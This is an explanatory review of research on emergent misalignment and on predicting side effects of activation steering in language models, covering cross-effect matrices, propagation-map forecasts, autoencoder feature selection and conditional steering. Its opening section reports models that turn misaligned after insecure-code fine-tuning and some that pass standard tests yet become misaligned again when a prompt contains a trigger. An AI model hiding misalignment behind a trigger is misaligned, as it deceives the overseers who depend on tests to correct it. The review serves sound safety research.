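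In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it depended heavily on superficial properties of the training data. Other researchers had reported that a little good data quickly reverses it. Wang and colleagues, for example, needed only 200 samples to reverse it after training on insecure code. When Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length, this rapid recovery largely disappeared. They also found that the internal changes others had linked to misalignment did not consistently track the behavior.

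The evidence supports shared traits as the main reason the harmful answers are so coherent, while overlap may influence which prompts trigger them. No experiment has yet separated their effects by changing the overlap while keeping the traits fixed.

Repeated editing worked better when researchers chose updates that disturbed other keys less. A shared trait calls for a different remedy, such as blocking the trait during training or changing what the examples imply about the assistant, for instance by including an explicit request for insecure code. Betley and colleagues cite experiments in which suppressing the harmful directions during fine-tuning greatly reduced misalignment. But Domingues and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in which some common remedies only hid the problem. The models passed the standard tests but became misaligned again when a prompt contained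 the right trigger.

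## Can the side effects of steering be predicted?

Unlike weight edits and fine-tuning, steering changes only a model's activations, so a developer can switch it off at any time, but it still has side effects. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) amplified one autoencoder feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, to make it refuse more dangerous requests. Refusals rose from 58 to 96 percent on one test. But accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell from 69 to 36 percent, even though the model didn't refuse any of the questions. Amplifying an unrelated feature for philosophy also hurt performance, so the damage isn't specific to refusal.

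### A first estimate

Steering replaces a layer's activation vector h with

h′ = h + αv,

where v is the steering direction and α is the strength. Researchers usually take v from a sparse autoencoder, or calculate the average difference between activations for prompts that express a behavior and prompts that suppress it.

Let φⱼ(h) be the value of feature j in a later layer. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, estimates the effect of a small push as

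change in φⱼ ≈ α ∇φⱼ(h)·v.

The gradient ∇φⱼ(h) points in the direction that raises feature j fastest, and its length is the rate of that increase. If the later layer computes feature j as a weighted sum, the gradient is the readout direction. Steering with a strength of 2 and an overlap of 0.1 would then raise "is in French" by 0.2 on every input.

Thresholds and gates make the effect of steering depend on the input. Suppose the readout passes through a ReLU with a threshold of 0.3, and steering adds 0.2 to the readout. If the readout starts at 0, the output doesn't change. If it starts at 0.2, the output rises from 0 to 0.1, and if it starts at 0.5, the output rises by the full 0.2. A gate that multiplies the readout by a second signal passes the whole push when that signal is 1 and none of it when it is 0.

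Later layers can also amplify the push, cancel it, or change which token an attention head attends to. The gradient accounts for these effects, but only for small pushes at one particular h. Any single number for one feature's effect on another is therefore an average over contexts, and it can be wrong for a given prompt.

### Measuring 67 behaviors against one another

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured these averages for 67 behaviors, such as taking initiative, showing empathy and giving minimal answers. They calculated each steering direction from about 50 pairs of prompts. In each model, between 47 and 52 directions reliably changed the behavior they were meant to change, and the researchers measured how each of these affected all 67 behaviors.

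For each direction, they found the range of strengths, from negative to positive, at which the text stayed coherent. They then generated four answers to each of 96 prompts at each of five strengths. The prompts covered six situations, from coding to emotional support, because a behavior can change only where it could appear. Another language model scored every answer on all 67 behaviors, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. Across all directions, there were about 128,000 answers per model.

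The result is a cross-effect matrix. Each row is a steered behavior (the source), each column is a measured behavior (the target), and each entry is the change in the target's score across the source's range of steering strengths. The researchers calculated the entries by fitting straight lines to the scores. The lines fitted fairly well, although between 12 and 23 percent of tests detected some curvature, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance.

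| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working steering directions | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Source–target pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Median size of these side effects, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variation in effect size explained by the target alone | 45% | 34% | 49% |
| Variation in effect size explained by the source alone | 8% | 15% | 5% |

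Steering along a typical direction changed 22 to 33 other behaviors. The largest side effect in Gemma-3-4B came from steering toward clear explanations of policy, which raised initiative by 1.09 points.

The controls support most of these findings. In a small test, steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength. The effects ranked similarly in matrices built from two separate halves of the prompts, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.86. A second judge from a different model family agreed closely with the first on a subset of answers. The judge's agreement with people is less certain. One of the researchers rated examples of 15 behaviors without seeing the judge's scores, and only four behaviors reached the level of agreement the researchers had set in advance.

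The side effects followed a few shared patterns. One axis, running from elaborate to terse answers, accounted for about 64 percent of the variance in each matrix of side effects. Steering toward the elaborate end increased initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching, and reduced minimal answers and punchy writing. By contrast, the strongest axis in the judge's scores for unsteered answers explained at most 10 percent of the variance. Answer length doesn't explain the elaborate-to-terse axis, which remained after the researchers removed the effect of length on the scores.

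### Why cosine similarity predicts so little

A common shortcut for predicting side effects is to compare two steering directions by their cosine similarity, which for directions of length one is their inner product. Ong and colleagues found that this explained 6, 1 and 19 percent of the variance in side effects in the three models. They also tried several variants, including one that gives less weight to the directions along which activations vary most. The best variant for each model explained between 19 and 23 percent. But the best variant wasn't the same for every model, and choosing it required the measurements that the shortcut was meant to replace.

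One limitation of cosine similarity is its symmetry. It predicts the same effect of A on B as of B on A, but the actual effects can have opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26 percent had opposite signs.

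The first-order estimate allows this because a behavior's steering direction can differ from its gradient. Take these two behaviors in a plane:

| Behavior | Steering direction | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.5, 0.9) |

The steering directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Steering A with strength 1 changes B by (0.5, 0.9)·(1, 0) = 0.5. Steering B changes A by (1, −1)·(0.6, 0.8) = −0.2. In this linear approximation, each direction still raises its own behavior, by 1 for A and 1.02 for B.

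A symmetric measure must get one sign wrong in every pair whose two effects have opposite signs. Even so, it could in principle get the sign right for 87 to 91 percent of the effects in the pairs that Ong and colleagues compared, so asymmetry explains only part of the failure. The larger problem is that the similarity between two steering directions contains no information about how later layers respond to either one.

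Predicting side effects from the similarity between directions is especially risky as a safety check. Similarity to the refusal direction had no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal in any of the three models. A steering direction with little similarity to the refusal direction can still change how often the model refuses.

### Forecasting from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues built a better forecast without steering the model at all. They collected between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers per model and recorded the activations at the steering layer and at another layer four or five layers later. From these, they fitted two things:

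- a propagation map W, which predicts the later activations from the earlier ones
- a linear probe rⱼ for each behavior, which predicts the judge's score from the later activations

The forecast for the effect of source i on target j is

(Wvᵢ)·rⱼ.

The map gives the push's effect at the later layer, and the probe converts that effect into a predicted change in the target. This calculation has the same form as the first-order estimate, but uses one fixed direction, Wᵀrⱼ, in place of the gradient. It can predict opposite signs because it represents the source with a steering direction and the target with a probe. It also works for behaviors that nobody has managed to steer.

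To test the forecast, the researchers held out each source in turn and compared the predicted ranking of its signed side effects with the measured ranking. They included only the 37 to 46 targets that the probes could detect reliably. The table gives the average rank correlations.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Propagation map and probes | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
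| Copying the effects of the most similar source already measured | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Estimated limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecast ranks effects clearly better than cosine similarity does, but remains far from the limit. It is better at predicting whether an effect will be an increase or a decrease. Among the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, it got the direction right for 68, 78 and 71 percent, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common direction.

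On this test, however, cosine similarity scored 66, 75 and 67 percent on the effects it flagged. The difference from the propagation map's scores was too small to distinguish from zero in any of the models. The map's main advantages are therefore that its rankings are better and that it covers behaviors that lack a working steering direction.

Most of the remaining error comes from the probes. Replacing the map's predicted activation change with the one measured during steering clearly helped only in Gemma-3-12B. But when the researchers refitted the readouts using measured side effects, the correlation for new sources rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. This shows that a much better linear readout exists, but training probes on ordinary text doesn't find it. This may be because a probe can rely on anything that usually accompanies a behavior. For example, an empathy probe could respond to emotional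 topics, but steering toward those topics wouldn't necessarily make the model more empathetic.

### Reading the matrix like a signaling pathway

The measures from cell biology fit the matrix directly. A row shows what one signal does to every output, so it measures output specificity. A column shows how one output responds to every signal, so it measures input fidelity. If Δᵢⱼ is the effect of source i on target j, the ratios for two behaviors are

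output specificity of i = |Δᵢᵢ| / |Δᵢⱼ|

input fidelity of j = |Δⱼⱼ| / |Δᵢⱼ|.

Absolute values are needed because steering can lower a score, whereas the cell measures compare amounts of protein, which cannot be negative. As in cells, fidelity is easier to interpret, because a one-point change in empathy may not mean the same as a one-point change in initiative.

The size of a side effect depended much more on which behavior was measured than on which one was steered. Some behaviors respond to almost any steering. In Gemma-3-4B, for instance, the use of examples changed by about a point when the researchers steered toward initiative, minimal answers or solving the user's problem. Large side effects don't prove low fidelity, because fidelity also depends on how much a behavior changes under its own direction. Suppose one behavior changes by 1 point under its own direction and 0.5 under the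 others, while a second changes by 0.2 and 0.1. The first has side effects five times as large, but both have a fidelity of 2.

Some behaviors seem to have poor fidelity. In Gemma-3-4B, steering caused 172 significant side effects on behaviors that their own steering directions had failed to change reliably. But those directions may have been bad estimates, so better ones could raise the fidelity.

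The matrix allows a fuller test because its diagonal holds each behavior's response to its own direction. For every column, researchers could divide the diagonal entry by the largest side effect and by the typical one. If the most sensitive targets had ratios near or below 1, poor fidelity would explain much of their sensitivity. If their ratios were as high as those of other targets, they would simply be easier to change. The test should use new prompts, because Ong and colleagues generally accepted a set of prompts only if the intended effect exceeded the largest side effect by a factor of 1.5 in a trial run, which could make fidelity look better than it is. It should also compare sources at strengths that disturb the model equally, since unequal pushes across rows would distort the ratios.

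### Accidental overlap or shared patterns?

Separate accidental overlaps between pairs of behaviors can't be the main cause of the side effects, because the matrix should then contain many unrelated patterns. It had only 4.6 to 4.9 effective dimensions (a count of the patterns that contribute substantially), while shuffled versions had 23 to 26.

Accidental overlap could still produce a single dominant pattern in the matrix if every steering direction happened to overlap with a feature for elaborate answers, and that feature affected many behaviors. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the random directions should also overlap with that feature by chance, yet they had almost no effect. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the random test was small and thresholds may remove a push spread thinly over many features.

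More likely, the steering directions contain elaboration because prompts that encourage initiative probably also encourage longer and more detailed answers, so the difference between the two sets of activations includes both. Alternatively, the model may use the same features for initiative and elaboration, which would make the side effect a shared-target effect. Researchers could distinguish these by removing the elaboration component from a steering direction and steering again. If initiative still increased without the side effects, the original direction had combined two separate behaviors. If initiative also stopped increasing, the two behaviors probably share a feature.

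Neither explanation accounts for every side effect. For about half of the individual side effects, most of the size came from something other than the main axis. In the Gemma models, this was especially true of safety behaviors such as recognizing harmful intent. A dominant pattern can therefore explain most of the total variance but miss the side effects a developer cares about most.

Some side effects of steering may come from accidental overlap between features, and differences between models fit that idea. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) measured how several steering methods affected behaviors across nine areas of safety. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's answers to political questions to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right. If the effect followed from the meaning of the behavior, it should have had the same direction in both models. But the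 models also had different training data, so they could have learned different associations. Siu and colleagues propose superposition as an explanation but stress that they didn't test it. Repeating the experiment on models that differ only in their random seeds would help separate the two explanations.

### Choosing autoencoder features that steer cleanly

A developer who steers with sparse autoencoder features often has several candidates. Duan tested whether a feature's properties can show in advance how cleanly it will steer. The test used 300 features in each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, Duan added its direction at the last token of various Wikipedia passages and measured two things:

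- **Stability** is how consistently steering changes the scores of possible next tokens. It is the average absolute cosine between the change on each passage and the mean change.
- **Collateral spread** is the number of later features that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in token scores.

A regression used properties of each feature, including how similar its direction is to its nearest neighbors in the autoencoder (crowding), how often it is active with other features, and how strongly its direction affects the token scores without passing through later layers. Its rankings of new features had correlations of 0.40 to 0.59 with a version of stability that also penalizes reversals, and 0.38 to 0.63 with the number of disturbed features. In all four models, it predicted both better than how often or how strongly a feature is active did alone.

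Duan then used the regressions to select 25 to 32 features predicted to steer cleanly and as many predicted to steer messily. The table shows how both groups performed on new passages with the main set of predictors for each model. Higher stability and lower collateral spread are better.

| Model | Stability, clean vs. messy | Collateral spread, clean vs. messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.61 vs. 0.54 | 3.49 vs. 4.01 |
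| Pythia-70M | 0.88 vs. 0.80 | 0.68 vs. 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.17 vs. 0.21 (not significant) | 0.43 vs. 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 vs. 0.21 (not significant) | 0.21 vs. 0.28 |

The selection improved both measures only in GPT-2, and the improvement in collateral spread wasn't significant after the strictest statistical correction. In Llama, the selected features disturbed about a quarter fewer others for the same overall effect. But stability was low in both groups in Llama and Gemma, so a feature's effect varied greatly between passages, even when the regression had predicted a clean one.

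The best single predictor also differed between models. Crowding worked best in GPT-2. The direct effect on token scores best predicted collateral spread in Pythia and Llama, while the size of the weights that detect the feature best predicted stability in Gemma. The autoencoders may explain much of this. Those for GPT-2 and Pythia had the most crowded directions. Gemma's had little crowding but many features active together, and Llama's had the most varied direct effects on token scores. Four combinations of model and autoencoder are too few to separate the influence of one from the other. When Duan replaced Llama's autoencoder with one four times as wide, the regression still worked, but selection improved stability instead of collateral spread.

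Crowding can also make a feature easier to steer. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured the steering strength needed to raise a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features with close neighbors generally needed less, and the rank correlation between crowding and required strength was as strong as −0.55. The researchers suggest that steering a feature also activates neighbors that promote the same behavior. This overlap might also increase side effects, as it did in GPT-2, but they didn't measure side effects. The correlation disappeared near the end of Gemma-2-2B, and in Qwen3-8B crowding predicted whether a feature could be steered but not how much strength it needed.

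A feature's label does not reliably predict the side effects of steering with it. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) found that the effects of steering Llama 3.1 with autoencoder features depended heavily on the layer, strength and context, and that features on similar themes were hard to tell apart.

### Steering only when necessary

Developers can reduce side effects without predicting them by steering only when a condition holds. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) describes CAST, which compares a prompt's activations with a direction that represents the condition. If the similarity passes a threshold, CAST steers the whole answer. Like a coincidence detector in a cell, it lets the steering signal through only when a second signal is present.

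O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest using a separate classifier to decide which prompts need steering. Their results for steering on every prompt show why lowering the strength may not be enough. Without steering, Phi-3 Mini refused 6 percent of safe prompts on one test. It refused 68 percent at the strength that cut its MMLU accuracy to 36 percent. At a lower strength, it still refused 41 percent, and its MMLU accuracy was 10 points lower than without steering.

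Steering only the prompts that a classifier flags can spare ordinary prompts this damage. It doesn't make the steering itself more precise, so a prompt flagged by mistake still gets the full side effects. Siu and colleagues found that CAST, which steers conditionally in this way, usually reduced side effects compared with unrestricted steering but did not eliminate them. It worked poorly for steering against bias because the prompts about bias resembled the ordinary prompts used to set the condition, so the steering switched on too often.

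A method can also adjust the strength continuously. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) introduces one called DSAS, which steers more strongly when it detects more of the unwanted content. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, add separate gates for the individual numbers in the residual stream:

h′ = h + αg(h)(m ⊙ v).

Here g(h) is the overall gate from CAST or DSAS, and m is a list of ones and zeros that selects which numbers to change. A number changes only if it reliably distinguishes toxic from harmless examples and its current value fits the toxic examples better. In Gemma-3-4B, 6.52 percent of continuations were toxic without steering. With the same limit on the loss of general ability, DSAS alone reduced this to 3.52 percent, and DSAS with the extra gates to 0.48 percent. But Fereidouni and colleagues measured general ability by MMLU and by how well the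 model predicted Wikipedia text, and both tests might miss a change in initiative or empathy.

Another approach chooses a different route to the same target. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, fix how closely the new activation x must align with the steering direction, then look for the x with the lowest cost

(x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h).

The matrix Σ, an average over ordinary activations, penalizes changes more along directions the model uses heavily. If one direction has a weight of 100 and another a weight of 1, a change of 0.1 has a penalty of 1 along the first and 0.01 along the second. BetaEdit protects existing knowledge from weight edits in much the same way. Across six benchmarks in Qwen2.5-14B, the penalty had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with accuracy, so it is a useful warning of general damage. But it is a single total and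 doesn't show which behaviors will change.

### A procedure for developers

These results suggest a way to use forecasts to decide what to test:

1. Check that the steering direction changes its intended behavior, and find the strengths at which the text stays coherent. Use the lowest strength that works.
2. List the behaviors that must not change, and collect ordinary answers to prompts where each could appear. Train a probe for each behavior, and set aside those that the probes can't recognize reliably for direct testing.
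3. If there are several candidate directions, calculate Wv for each. In the study by Ong and colleagues, a longer Wv generally went with more total side effects, though the evidence was weak for Gemma-3-4B after they accounted for steering strength. For autoencoder features, measure a few hundred from the same model and autoencoder, then use Duan's method to rank the rest.
4. Use the propagation map to predict whether each behavior will increase or decrease. To predict which will change most, use the average effects of earlier steering if they are available. Of the five behaviors this method ranked highest, 42 to 54 percent were among the largest side effects, compared with 25 to 34 percent for the propagation map.
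5. Steer the model and measure the behaviors with the largest predicted effects, along with every behavior whose failure would be serious, whatever the forecast. Include several strengths, unsteered answers and random directions for comparison.
6. Add a condition if the side effects are too large. Then repeat the tests, especially on harmless prompts that resemble those meant to trigger the steering.

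Predicting side effects saves work only when there are many steering directions to compare. Measuring the full matrix took about 128,000 answers, but one row, which covers a single direction, took only 1,920. The researchers collected roughly as many to fit the map and probes, so a developer with one direction could measure its side effects directly with about the same amount of work.

A forecast also can't show that steering is safe. When Ong and colleagues flagged the tenth of effects predicted to be largest, they caught only 18 to 23 percent of the actual largest tenth. When they flagged the half predicted to be largest, they still missed about a third of that tenth. The forecasts cover average effects on known behaviors in a limited set of prompts, so both the forecasts and the tests can miss a rare failure. The researchers also steered with only one direction at a time. Because of thresholds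 and gates, the side effects of two directions together may not equal the sum of their separate effects.
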